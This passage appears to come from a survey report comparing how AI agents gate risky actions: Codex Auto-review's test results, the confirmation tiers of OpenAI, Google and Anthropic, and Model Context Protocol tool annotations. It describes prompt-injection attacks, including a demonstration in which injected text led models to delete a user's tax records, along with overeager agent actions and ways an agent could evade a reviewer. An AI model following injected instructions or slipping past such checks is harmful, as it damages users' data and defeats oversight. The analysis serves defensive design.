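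The user can approve a denied action by selecting it from a list. This permits one retry of that exact action, and the retry goes back to the reviewer with a note that the user approved it. The reviewer can still refuse if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial. If a review times out or fails because of a technical error, the action does not run. After a timeout, Codex tells the agent that the delay does not prove the action was unsafe.

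### The April 2026 results

Trębacz and colleagues show how Auto-review reduces interruptions, using a snapshot of 10,000 actions from Codex's use inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280. The other 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, the user would have seen 720 prompts instead of 3. The proportions vary with the kind of work and the sandbox settings.

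The snapshot does not show whether the 713 approvals were correct. OpenAI measured accuracy using one set of real requests and several sets of dangerous cases.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections, selected attack types | 99.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections, all attack types | 90.2% denied |
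| Hard cases from MonitoringBench | 96.1% caught |

The real requests came from OpenAI's internal Codex sessions in March 2026. Auto-review disagreed with the user on fewer than one in a hundred of them, so it rarely obstructs users. But the test counts the user's approval as correct, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that tired or inexpert users approve commands they do not fully understand. The reviewer may therefore have been right in some of the disagreements.

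OpenAI created synthetic dangerous actions because its traffic contained too few real ones. The overeager cases covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Auto-review missed 9.7% of them, while Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions in March. This is weak evidence that Auto-review is better, because synthetic cases can make the danger more obvious than it would be in real work. Anthropic's classifier also missed a smaller share of synthetic exfiltration attempts than of real overeager actions.

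The MonitoringBench test is also more lenient because it scores whole sessions. The reviewer succeeds if it would reject any action in the session, so in practice it might object only after the damage was done.

These rates don't cover harm inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent hiding its intentions could act there without triggering Auto-review, or could write a request that looks harmless. They recommend other monitoring for that risk, including of the agent's reasoning.

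### When is a missed deletion a mistake?

The 99.3% result for prompt injections covers attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data to an outside service. When OpenAI also counted destructive deletions and data tampering, the share denied fell to 90.2%, a figure that appears only in a footnote. Auto-review must have denied considerably less than 90.2% of the added attacks. If they made up half of all cases, for example, it would have denied only about 81% of them.

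Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because they were not serious enough, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. This is plausible for deletions. An injected instruction might lead an agent to remove a temporary file that the next test run will recreate. But deleting the copy of a stolen password does not make the password secret again. A reviewer that looks for serious or irreversible damage could reasonably allow the file deletion and block the password theft.

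But the user did not ask for either action. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions to delete a worthless file may follow more harmful ones next. OpenAI says Auto-review should block instructions from untrusted content that conflict with the user's, so allowing an injected deletion can count as a miss even if the deletion is harmless.

The reviewer may therefore have scored lower because it underestimated the damage in some cases, and in others judged the damage correctly but applied a stricter standard than the benchmark for what counts as serious. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases were of each kind, and "often" allows for some in which its researchers thought the reviewer was wrong. The explanation would be easier to assess if people who had not seen the reviewer's decisions had rated the seriousness of each deletion in advance.

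### Changes since April

The April results are for one version of the reviewer, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model with a low level of reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising danger and the user's intentions. According to *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026), OpenAI had already given the reviewing model its own name, codex-auto-review, so that it could replace the model without updating the software on users' computers. The current reviewer may therefore perform differently, although OpenAI still directs readers to the April results in its documentation.

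Changes to the written policy can also alter what counts as dangerous. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released a version of Codex with new reviewer instructions, and four days later it restored the old ones. In the release note, OpenAI attributed the reversal to a "prompting regression", meaning that the new wording had made the reviewer worse. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026) reports that the reviewer had begun to treat ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as exfiltration. The uploads had not become more dangerous, but the new instructions had changed which destinations counted as trusted.

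## Agents that use screens and browsers: lists of everyday actions

Claude Code and Codex work mostly through commands and file edits, which a checkpoint can inspect before they run. Other agents look at screenshots and operate the mouse and keyboard. This lets them use almost any website or program, but their tool calls show much less about what will happen. Vendors have therefore written the rules for these agents as lists of everyday actions, such as paying, posting, logging in and deleting.

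### What a click tells a checkpoint

A model that uses OpenAI's computer tool can request nine actions: click, double-click, scroll, type, wait, press a key, drag, move the pointer and take a screenshot. In an example from OpenAI, the model requests a left click 405 pixels across and 157 pixels down, which selects a search box, and then types "penguin". On another page, a click on the same spot could buy a plane ticket, and the tool call would look identical. By contrast, a command that deletes a Git branch names both the operation and the branch.

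Developers can recover some of the missing meaning. Google's recent Gemini models attach an "intent" to each click, such as "Click the search box to type the destination." But the same model chooses each click and writes its intent, so if it has misread the page or been redirected by a prompt injection, the description may be wrong too. Anthropic withholds similar commentary from Claude Code's classifier for that reason.

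According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the automatic safety check in its browser extension has access to the latest screenshot. The screenshot shows which button the agent is about to press, but it also exposes the check to any text an attacker has put on the page.

Developers who know the page in advance can use fixed rules. One of OpenAI's sample programs opens a page about a parcel and permits left clicks only inside a control labelled "Show pickup details". It checks the control's position again just before clicking, in case the page has shifted. This approach is hard to extend to an agent that browses unfamiliar websites.

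OpenAI also offers tools that identify a button by its label. For its GPT-6 Astra model, it recommends letting the model write short programs to operate the screen. A program can be more informative than a list of coordinates, but it can perform many actions in one call, so OpenAI tells developers to build permission checks into the functions the program uses.

Knowing what an agent intends to do may not be enough to predict what it will do. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a 16-pixel checkbox on a very high-resolution display, which shrinks to about 5 pixels in a reduced screenshot, so the model may miss it. Google named clicking the wrong button and filling in the wrong form as possible failures of its 2025 computer-use model. If an agent aims for "Archive" and hits "Delete", a checkpoint that approved the intended action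 would have let the deletion through.

### OpenAI's three confirmation levels

In its guide for developers who build screen-using agents, OpenAI sorts actions into three levels. At the strictest level, the agent hands control to the user, who performs the step personally. This applies to:

- the final step of changing a password
- getting past a browser or website safety barrier, such as a paywall or a warning about an insecure connection

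At the middle level, the agent asks immediately before acting, even if the user requested the action at the start. This applies to:

- deleting data, whether on the computer or in the cloud
- changing account permissions, sharing settings or lasting forms of access, such as the keys that let programs into an account
- solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors
- installing or running newly downloaded software, scripts or browser extensions, or running code in the browser's console
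- sending, posting or submitting something, or otherwise representing the user to a third party
- subscribing to notifications or unsubscribing from them
- confirming a financial transaction
- changing system settings, such as security settings, a VPN (a private network connection) or the computer's password
- taking medical-care actions

At the loosest level, approval in the user's opening request can be enough. This applies to:

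- logging in to a site the user asked to visit
- accepting the browser's permission prompts
- passing an age check
- accepting "are you sure?" warnings from third parties
- uploading files
- moving or renaming files
- entering code that the model wrote into tools or the operating system
- transmitting sensitive data, if the user explicitly approved that particular use

If the opening request doesn't clearly cover one of these, the agent should ask right before doing it. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Computer use* guide had the same entries in the same levels.

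The levels don't match very closely how easily an action can be undone. The agent must always ask before unsubscribing the user from notifications, even though the user can usually subscribe again. Approval in advance can be enough for uploading a file, which may be impossible to get back if it goes to the wrong website. The entry for deletion makes no exception for files the user could recover from the trash. OpenAI doesn't explain why it put each action at its level, but several entries in the middle level involve acting in the user's name or changing who has access to something.

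Some actions fit two levels. Changing the computer's password is on the middle list, but the final step of any password change is on the strictest list. Emailing a medical record counts both as sending something, which always needs confirmation, and as transmitting sensitive data, which the user can approve in advance. A developer has to decide which entry applies, and the stricter one is safer.

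None of the three levels bans an action outright. OpenAI leaves bans to developers and advises them to keep a list of permitted websites and actions and block everything else.

OpenAI counts only the user's instructions as approval. It accepts what users type themselves as a valid statement of what they want, even if the action is high-risk, but treats web pages, emails, uploaded documents and pasted text as untrusted. For example, if a user uploads a club newsletter that tells members to pay their fees, the newsletter doesn't authorise the agent to pay. If something on the screen looks like a prompt injection, the agent should stop and ask the user what to do.

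### Asking at the point of risk

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a restaurant table for Friday. Under OpenAI's guidance, the agent should ask for confirmation just before it submits the booking, not at the outset. It can first search for restaurants, compare menus and select a time, so that the user can approve a particular restaurant, time and deposit. If several risky steps are imminent and well defined, the agent can ask about them together, but it shouldn't seek approval for later steps that are still unclear.

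Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* also describes a different order of approval, used in manual mode in the older version of the side panel. Claude first presents a plan that lists the websites it will use and explains its approach. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works independently within it but still asks before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. The user can correct a bad plan early, but approves much of the work before seeing the details.

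OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as transmission, whether or not the agent presses "Submit". A web page can record what someone types as they type it, so the website may have the data before the form is submitted. Opening a web address that contains sensitive data also counts, because the request sends the address to the website.

OpenAI's definition of sensitive data includes contact details, precise location and browsing history, as well as passwords and medical information. So in the restaurant example, the agent needs approval before it types the user's phone number, unless the user has already agreed to that use. The approval request should name the data, the recipient and the purpose.

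Under the sample instructions Google offers developers, an agent asks for confirmation later than it would under OpenAI's. It fills in the whole form and asks just before the final click. To send money, for instance, it enters the recipient's details and the amount, then stops before pressing "Send". However, Google requires confirmation before the agent reveals identifiers such as a social security or credit card number. The two companies differ most clearly over ordinary details such as phone numbers. An agent following Google's instructions could type one and then ask, while an agent following OpenAI's would ask first.

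### Who enforces the levels

OpenAI's levels are guidance that each developer has to implement. OpenAI says that a model's request to act "is not user permission". The developer's application should decide whether to carry out the request, pause for approval or hand over to the user. OpenAI supplies wording that developers can add to the model's instructions, but warns that instructions don't replace checks in the application. One of its sample programs asks for approval before running any code the model has written. A developer who removes that approval step has to build the checks for specific actions separately.

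The model also sometimes asks for confirmation on its own, and OpenAI has made this behaviour easier to adjust. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company had previously trained a single confirmation policy into the model. It trained GPT-5.4 to follow written policies instead, one from OpenAI for high-risk actions and one that each developer can customise. OpenAI can now correct its policy without retraining the model, and two applications that use the same model can ask for approval at different points. When GPT-5.4 was released in March 2026, end users could not yet write their own policies.

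### Operator's policy and results in 2025

OpenAI was already using similar categories in January 2025, when it released its browser agent, Operator. It graded Operator's actions by how much harm they could do and how easily they could be reversed. It graded both the user's goals, such as buying a pair of shoes, and the steps involved, such as searching for shoes and completing the purchase.

Operator asked for confirmation before steps such as making a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. It refused some tasks, including banking transactions and stock trades. On sensitive sites, such as email services, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

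To find out how often the agent made mistakes, OpenAI gave it 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, with these safeguards switched off. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed 8 of them within a few minutes. The other 5 were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

- an email to the wrong recipient
- two cases of removing labels from emails in bulk
- a medication reminder with the wrong date
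- the wrong item in a food order

With only 100 tasks, the true rate of these more serious errors could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. The list also shows why it is hard to rank actions by type. Creating a reminder is normally harmless and easy to undo, but a medication reminder with the wrong date could hurt someone before anyone notices the mistake.

OpenAI then tested the safeguards on 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action, and Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it. This measure, called recall, doesn't count unnecessary prompts, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. In a separate synthetic test, Operator refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it was supposed to refuse.

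OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from the agent's mistakes by about 90%. Harm to real users seems likely to fall by less, because they have to notice the mistake when the agent asks them to confirm. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved more than half of the forbidden actions.

The confirmations also depended on the model doing the task. If Operator mistook a "Place order" button for a step towards the checkout page, it could make the purchase without asking for confirmation. Claude Code and Codex can have a second model review an action, which gives another chance to catch the error.

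OpenAI's later results improved most for the actions with the highest stakes. In May 2025, OpenAI reported 94% recall for an updated Operator, which asked before every financial transaction in the test. That July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported 91.0% recall for Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, compared with 90.8% for the original Operator and 92.1% for the updated one on the same test. Overall recall had barely changed, though OpenAI thought the 91.0% was an underestimate because of limitations in the test. Among the most critical actions, ChatGPT agent asked before 100% of financial transactions and permission changes, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

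### Which categories have moved

OpenAI required confirmation for purchases, messages and deletions in January 2025, and its current developer guide still does. Its treatment of banking and investment has changed. Operator refused both, and in July 2025 OpenAI still wanted ChatGPT agent to refuse account transfers and gambling. The agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers, and 97% of disallowed ones, such as gambling. Both versions of Operator refused more of the high-stakes tasks. The current developer guide lists financial transactions among the actions to confirm every time and makes no separate exception for transfers or stock trades.

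The rule for moving files has also changed. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces part of Operator's instructions, extracted by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. They required the agent to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, including moving files, editing data and making appointments, but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a shopping cart. In the current guide, a user can approve moving or renaming files in advance. Editing data and making appointments no longer have their own entries.

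The missing entry for edits could matter because two of Operator's five serious errors were bulk removals of email labels, which leave the messages in place and send nothing to anyone. A developer who followed the current list literally might let the agent remove labels without asking. OpenAI also advises more generally that a person should be involved in anything hard to reverse. That would cover many such cases, but only if the developer or the model identifies the change as hard to reverse.

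These moves don't necessarily mean OpenAI now considers the actions safer. Operator was a research preview for a limited group of users, and OpenAI decided what the agent would do. The current guide is for developers, some of whom may build an agent for a single purpose, with its own limits on spending or access. OpenAI may have relaxed the rule on stock trades because it judged the danger differently, or because it now expects developers to make that decision.

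### Google's policies

Google puts more of the classification in its own service. When a Gemini model requests an action, a safety system can label it as allowed, needing confirmation or blocked. The application has to act on the label, for example by showing the user a prompt. The system uses seven categories:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Financial transactions | Payments, retail checkout and regulated goods |
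| Sensitive data modification | Changes to health, financial or government records |
| Communication tool | Sending emails, chat messages or drafts |
| Account creation | Registering new accounts on websites |
| Data modification | Changing, sharing or deleting stored files and data |
| User consent management | Cookie banners and privacy prompts |
| Legal terms and agreements | Terms of service and binding contracts |

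Google's strictest response is to block an action, but Google doesn't list the actions it always blocks. It mentions blocking only for financial transactions, some of which need confirmation instead. The user has to take over for cookie banners and privacy prompts. Developers can ask to switch off selected categories, such as data modification for an agent that archives old log files, but the system may still ask for confirmation.

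Google's sample instructions are a second list that overlaps with the first. They require confirmation before the agent logs in to an account, downloads a file or looks at the user's browsing history. They also "forbid" the agent to accept legal terms or solve a CAPTCHA, but then tell it to ask the user for permission to proceed. Google's ban can therefore work much like OpenAI's rule to confirm every time.

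The loosest class in the sample instructions covers every action that isn't on the list, and the agent should carry out those actions without asking. This reduces interruptions, but it also lets the agent take any risky action that Google or the developer forgot to list. Bulk label removal could be one such action.

### Anthropic's rules for Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's Claude models use websites for the user. It has the longest list of outright bans among these schemes. As the permissions guide stood in late August 2026, Anthropic prohibited the agent from doing the following, whatever permissions the user had given:

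- making purchases or other financial transactions
- trading or making investments
- giving investment or financial advice
- creating accounts
- handling sensitive credit card or identity data
- downloading files from untrusted sources
- permanently deleting anything, including emails, files and messages
- modifying system files
- carrying out instructions found in emails or web content

The last entry is the only one based on where an instruction comes from rather than what the agent does. It is meant to stop prompt injections, but taken literally, it would also prevent a user from telling the agent to "do what my manager asks in this email".

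Claude needs explicit permission in every mode for a second group of actions: changing permission settings, granting authorisations and entering potentially sensitive information into a website. A user can choose to always allow actions on a trusted site, but Claude will still ask before granting an authorisation, entering sensitive information or downloading a file.

How all other actions are handled depends on the mode. In the newer side panel's manual mode, Claude asks before each action. In automatic mode, the panel's default, a safety check reviews each action and allows it, blocks it or pauses for the user. The loosest mode skips all approvals, and Anthropic says nothing checks the agent's actions automatically. The bans still apply in that mode, so they presumably depend largely on Claude's training to refuse.

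Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about some of the rules. The November 2026 version of the safety page has a shorter list of prohibitions: stock trading and investment, bypassing CAPTCHAs, entering sensitive data, and collecting images of faces. But the permissions guide allows entering sensitive data with permission. The safety page also mentions asking for confirmation before entering such data, which would be unnecessary if the ban were absolute. The November list omits purchases, and Anthropic tells users there that they remain responsible for any the agent makes. Anthropic may have lifted the ban on purchases or simply written a shorter summary.

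The safety page also describes limits based on the website. The extension cannot open adult sites or known sites for pirated content, and it asks before visiting a financial site. These rules are easier to enforce than rules about clicks, because the checkpoint can read a web address. They are also cruder, since checking a bank balance and emptying the account happen on the same site.

Across the three companies, the strictest and loosest classes look like this:

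| Scheme | Strictest class | Loosest class |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's developer guide | The user takes over to finish a password change or get past a safety barrier | Approval in the opening request is enough for logins, uploads, moving files and several other actions |
| Google's safety policies and sample instructions | Google can block some financial transactions, and the user takes over for cookie banners | The agent carries out anything not on the confirmation list |
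| Claude in Chrome, August 2026 | Anthropic bans purchases, new accounts, permanent deletions and the other actions on its list | With approvals skipped, actions outside the bans and the explicit-permission list run without a prompt |

Anthropic's advice to developers about the same kinds of action differs from its approach in its own extension. *Best practices* recommends that an agent pause for confirmation before anything irreversible, such as submitting a form, making a purchase, sending a message or modifying data. It doesn't sort actions into tiers or tell developers to ban purchases. Although a purchase is no more dangerous in Anthropic's extension than in a developer's shopping application, the developer can restrict the agent to one shop and show the user the final price, while the extension has to work across much of the web.

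## The Model Context Protocol: four labels that many vendors share

In the schemes described so far, one company usually decides both how to sort actions and how to respond to them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides those jobs between the tool's maker, who can label the tool (for instance, as destructive), and the agent's maker, who decides what to do about the label.

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in 2024. A server is a program that offers tools, such as searching a mailbox or creating a calendar event. A client is the application that runs the agent, such as a chatbot or a code editor. According to the protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification, the client requests a list of the server's tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and inputs. The client then passes the model's tool calls to the server, and can ask the user first.

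### The four labels

A server's list can include tool annotations, labels that describe how each tool behaves. Four of them bear on risk, and each is either true or false. The meanings below come from the Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers. The last column shows how a March 2026 post on the protocol's blog suggests clients behave when the label is true.

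| Label | True | False | If missing, assume | What a client can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool only reads and changes nothing | The tool can change its environment | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| Destructive | The tool can make destructive changes | The tool only adds things | True | Show a warning before the call |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | Repeating a call can have a further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
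| Open-world | The tool can interact with an unpredictable or changing set of outside entities, as web search does | The tool works in a closed, well-defined domain, such as memory | True | Check the output for untrusted content and note that the call crosses a trust boundary |

The destructive and idempotent labels matter mainly for tools that are not read-only.

The defaults are deliberately cautious. If a server's maker omits all four labels, the client should assume that the tool can change things, destroy things, do further damage if called twice, and reach the outside world. A maker who wants users to see fewer prompts therefore has to declare that a tool is safe.

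Clients can also combine labels. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how 41 open-source applications and developer toolkits handle MCP tool calls. They found that OpenAI's Codex asks the user by default unless a tool is labeled non-destructive and also either read-only or closed-world. A tool that adds a line to a local notebook could run without a prompt if it is labeled non-destructive and closed-world, but a tool that posts the same line on a public website should require one.

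In these definitions, the opposite of "destructive" is "additive", not "reversible". A tool that sends email creates a message and deletes nothing, so its maker could reasonably label it non-destructive, even though sending is hard to reverse. A client can't determine from any of the four labels whether an action can be undone.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) points out a similar gap in the idempotent label. Suppose the connection drops just after an agent tells a tool to pay an invoice. If the tool is idempotent, the client can safely send the request again. If it isn't, a second request might pay the invoice twice, and the labels don't let the client find out whether the first payment went through.

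### Why a safe label needs a trusted server

A server can label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files when the agent calls it, because the protocol doesn't check the label against the tool's code. Labeling a harmless tool destructive leads only to an unnecessary prompt, but if a deletion tool is labeled read-only and the client skips the prompt, the user can lose files without being asked. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

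Before the protocol's designers adopted the labels in March 2025, they argued about whether clients should rely on them. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use information that it knew it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server. The designers compromised by calling each label a hint, so the names in the code are readOnlyHint, destructiveHint, idempotentHint and openWorldHint. Each client decides how much weight to give them.

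The blog distinguishes hints from contracts. A hint informs a decision and is still useful if some servers get it wrong. Software enforces a contract, so others can rely on it. If a company needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out, it needs network controls or a sandbox.

The exception for trusted servers makes sense for a company that runs its own servers behind a login, but less for someone who installs a stranger's server from the internet. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, most clients nevertheless treat any installed server as trusted and make no further distinction. Installing a server to try one tool may therefore lead the client to trust the labels on all of that server's tools.

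### Tools that are dangerous together

Even an accurate label describes only one tool. A tool that searches email is read-only, but whether it is dangerous depends on what other tools the agent can use.

Simon Willison has named three conditions that together make data theft possible:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate with the outside

He calls the combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent that meets all three conditions can read a prompt injection, follow its instructions to look up private data, and send that data out. Meta's Rule of Two, described earlier, uses similar conditions but also includes the ability to change things.

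The Model Context Protocol blog cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. The calendar server supplied the attacker's text, and the code tool let the agent act on it. An agent with unrestricted command-line access is exposed to this kind of attack whether or not it uses MCP, but the protocol makes the combination easier to assemble because users routinely connect servers from several makers in one session. Only the client has the full list of connected tools. The maker of the calendar server cannot know about the code tool, so no label on the calendar server can express the danger.

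The four labels give the client limited help in spotting the combination. No label marks private data. The open-world label doesn't distinguish between Willison's other two conditions, since it covers both web search, which brings in untrusted text, and email, which sends data out. A mailbox tool might meet all three conditions by itself, since it can read private messages, bring in text from strangers and send replies.

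The read-only label can make an attack easier. A tool that fetches web pages changes nothing, so its maker can truthfully call it read-only. But opening a web address can transmit private data, according to OpenAI's guide for screen-using agents. A client that automatically approves every read-only tool would let the request through. Codex's default rule would too, if the tool's maker had also labelled it non-destructive.

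The Model Context Protocol blog quotes a more direct solution from a commenter on Willison's newsletter. Labels would mark tools that can read private data, bring in untrusted content or send data out. Once the agent had read untrusted content, the client would treat the session as tainted and either block any action that could send data out or ask the user to approve it.

### One word, several readings

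Vendors that use the same four labels don't always mean the same thing by them, and the open-world label varies most. *Tool Annotations*, written for customers of the sales software company Outreach, marks every tool open-world because they all reach Outreach's own backend. According to *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026), StackOne, which connects agents to business software, also marks all its tools open-world, but its reason is that they call other companies' services.

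Others look at the question from the server's side. Nuxt, a framework for building websites, offers a toolkit for making MCP servers. The toolkit's guide, *Annotations & input examples*, marks a tool that deletes a user's account as closed-world because it doesn't touch external systems. PAIML's *Type-Safe Tool Annotations*, part of a course for developers, likewise treats an internal database as closed-world.

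The protocol allows both readings. Its blog says "external" could mean anything beyond the user's computer or anything beyond a company's network, depending on where the server runs. But if every tool is open-world, as in Outreach's reading, the label cannot help a client distinguish a tool that looks up a sales record from one that emails a stranger.

Some guides go further and tie the label to data moving in a particular direction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains it with examples of sending data out, such as emailing or posting on social media. The protocol's own example, web search, mostly brings content in. A developer who had read only the guide might leave the label off a search tool whose results could contain a prompt injection.

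"Destructive" has at least three meanings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* defines it as performing irreversible actions, and PraisonAI's *MCP Tool Annotations Module*, the documentation for an agent-building framework, advises using it for tools that delete or modify data irreversibly. Outreach applies it to any tool that may "modify or destroy data". StackOne applies it only to actions whose listed effects include "delete", so actions that only write are non-destructive.

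The table shows how each written definition classifies a tool that overwrites a customer's phone number, and whether Codex's default rule would then require a prompt.

| Definition | Destructive? | Open-world? | Would Codex ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The protocol's, for a closed database | Yes, because overwriting is more than adding | No | Yes |
| Outreach | Yes, because the tool modifies data | Yes | Yes |
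| StackOne | No, because the effect is "write" | Yes | Yes |
| Nuxt, for an internal database | No, because the guide marks updates non-destructive | No | No |

The phone number is equally hard to recover in all four cases, and everyone in the table could agree on how dangerous it is to lose one. Codex would skip the prompt in the last case because Nuxt's guide defines two words differently.

Vendors disagree even about the technical-sounding idempotent label. Nuxt marks deletion as idempotent because deleting the same user twice has no additional effect. PraisonAI marks it as not idempotent because, according to a comment in its sample code, "Deleting twice has different effects". The second attempt may well return an error, but the protocol defines the label by effects on the environment, which favours Nuxt's reading.

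PraisonAI's software can also guess labels from tool names. Words such as "show", "list" and "get" suggest a read-only tool, while "memory", "session" and "local" suggest a closed one. This saves developers work, but a name is weak evidence of what a tool does. For example, a tool called "get messages" might also mark those messages as read.

### How many tools carry labels

Estimates of how many tools carry the labels vary widely with the sample. In July 2026 Trofimov and Novikov queried every server in the official MCP registry that was available over the internet and received details of 98,291 tools. Of these, 74% had at least one of the four labels. One publisher had supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every label on all of them. Without that publisher's tools, the figure was 52.8%.

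Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tested a different part of the registry, the servers that users install on their own computers. Afsar drew 400 at random and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying passwords. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools, or 18%.

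Afsar's results also suggest that whether a tool has annotations depends more on its maker's habits than on how risky the tool is. Of the 194 working servers with at least one tool, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. In a hand-picked group of well-known servers, 41.5% of tools had no annotations, so studies of only popular servers are likely to overstate coverage.

A filled-in label isn't necessarily useful to a client. Trofimov and Novikov found a value for the destructive label on 65.8% of tools, but most of those tools were read-only, which makes the label irrelevant. Only 3.1% of all tools were labeled as performing a destructive operation. In a different sample, drawn from 40 software repositories, Yao and colleagues classed 319 of 1,519 tools (21%) as destructive. They used a broader definition, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many destructive tools aren't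 labeled as destructive.

### How accurate the labels are

The studies of coverage counted labels but did not test whether they were correct. Yao and colleagues came closest to measuring this by comparing tools' labels with their code. They sampled 1,000 repositories from the registry, used a program to find tools that might be destructive, and had two language models read the code of 366 of those tools. After a third model settled disagreements, 269 tools were judged destructive.

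Yao and colleagues then calculated what would happen if every client asked the user about any tool that its maker hadn't labelled read-only or non-destructive. In about 5.4% of pairings of a destructive tool with a client, the tool would still run without approval, because it was labelled safe and its server had no check of its own. Including destructive tools that the search program had missed raised the figure to at least 10.6%.

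These percentages measure only some of the errors. They omit harmless tools labeled destructive and any mistakes in the other labels. They may also count some defensible labels as mistakes, partly because the definitions differ. Yao and colleagues classed sending messages and moving money as destructive, while the protocol lets a maker label a purely additive tool non-destructive. Two people also checked a sample of the models' classifications. In all five cases where they disagreed with the models about whether a tool was destructive, they thought the action was reversible or harmless.

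A tool's written description, like its annotations, can fail to match its code, and the model chooses tools largely from these descriptions. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that clients check each tool's description against its code before making the tool available, and disable or downgrade the tool if they don't match.

### What clients do with them

A correct label doesn't protect users if the client ignores it. Yao and colleagues examined 41 applications and toolkits, and in 39 of them, labelling a tool destructive made no difference to an ordinary call. Of those 39, 32 had no approval step by default. The other seven asked the user before ordinary calls whether or not the tool was labelled destructive, though one of them, the code editor VS Code, skipped the prompt for read-only tools. Of the remaining two clients, only Codex based its decision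 on the labels, while Qwen Code used an AI classifier.

Sixteen of the 32 were toolkits, whose makers often leave approval to the developer building the finished product. The other 16 were among the study's 25 finished applications. Some of the best-known products are not open-source, so Yao and colleagues used documentation to add seven of them, including Claude Code and Cursor. Adding them lowered the share of pairings in which a destructive tool could run without approval from 60.7% to 47.5%.

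Server makers may be counting on more protection than this. Outreach tells its customers that most clients ask for confirmation before running a destructive tool. The maker of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, turned off the server's own confirmation step by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Yao and colleagues estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step of their own, and that another 20% have only the label. The split between the two groups is uncertain, but their total is fairly firm, at between 82% and 95%.

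They also tested what happens when an attacker exploits this. They built a server with two tools, one that listed notes and one that deleted them, and labelled the second destructive. A user asked the agent to list the notes and delete one called "old draft". The list contained an injected instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. The researchers ran the task through four toolkits with five inexpensive models. The models tried to delete the tax records in 180 of 400 runs, and every attempt succeeded. One model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never tried. The label had no effect because none of the toolkits asked the user about the deletion.

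If clients followed the protocol's cautious defaults, the share of unapproved pairings in the 25 applications would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But users would also see many more unnecessary prompts. Among tools that the search program wrongly flagged as dangerous, the share of pairings that led to a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Because people quickly stop reading prompts, some of the protection would probably be lost.

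### Proposals for more labels

Some permission prompts are unnecessary because a label covers every possible use of a tool. *SEP-1862*, a proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), gives the example of a tool called "manage_files" that can read, write and delete. Its maker has to label it destructive because it can delete, so a client may ask the user for permission even for a call that only reads. Under Morrow's proposal, the client would first send the server the planned inputs, and the server would return labels for that call. The fixed labels would remain as a description of the worst case.

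This would make labels more precise, but a client would still have to trust the server that supplied them. The server would also receive the inputs before the user had approved the call. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends showing inputs to the user first, to prevent exfiltration, so a client would need to choose carefully which inputs to send for checking.

Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI have also proposed trust and sensitivity annotations, based on problems their companies had using MCP. These labels would apply to the data a tool returns as well as to the tool. A server could label a result as sensitive, private, from the open world or possibly malicious, and the client would keep those labels attached as the agent used the data. Items in the same search results could have different labels. The proposed labels match Willison's conditions much more closely than the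 existing ones do. A client could detect that the agent had read both a private document and a stranger's web page, and ask the user before sending anything out.

A public repository for experiments includes *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, kapil8811's code for trying out these annotations. The code has labels for medical, financial and personal data, for the source and destination of data, and for how severe an outcome could be.

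A third proposal would add a broader set of labels for governance and user interfaces. Jonathan Hefner, one of the protocol's maintainers, reviewed an early draft and said it wasn't clear how the labels would change a client's behavior. Smaller proposals would add labels for unsafe output, secrets and trusted tools.

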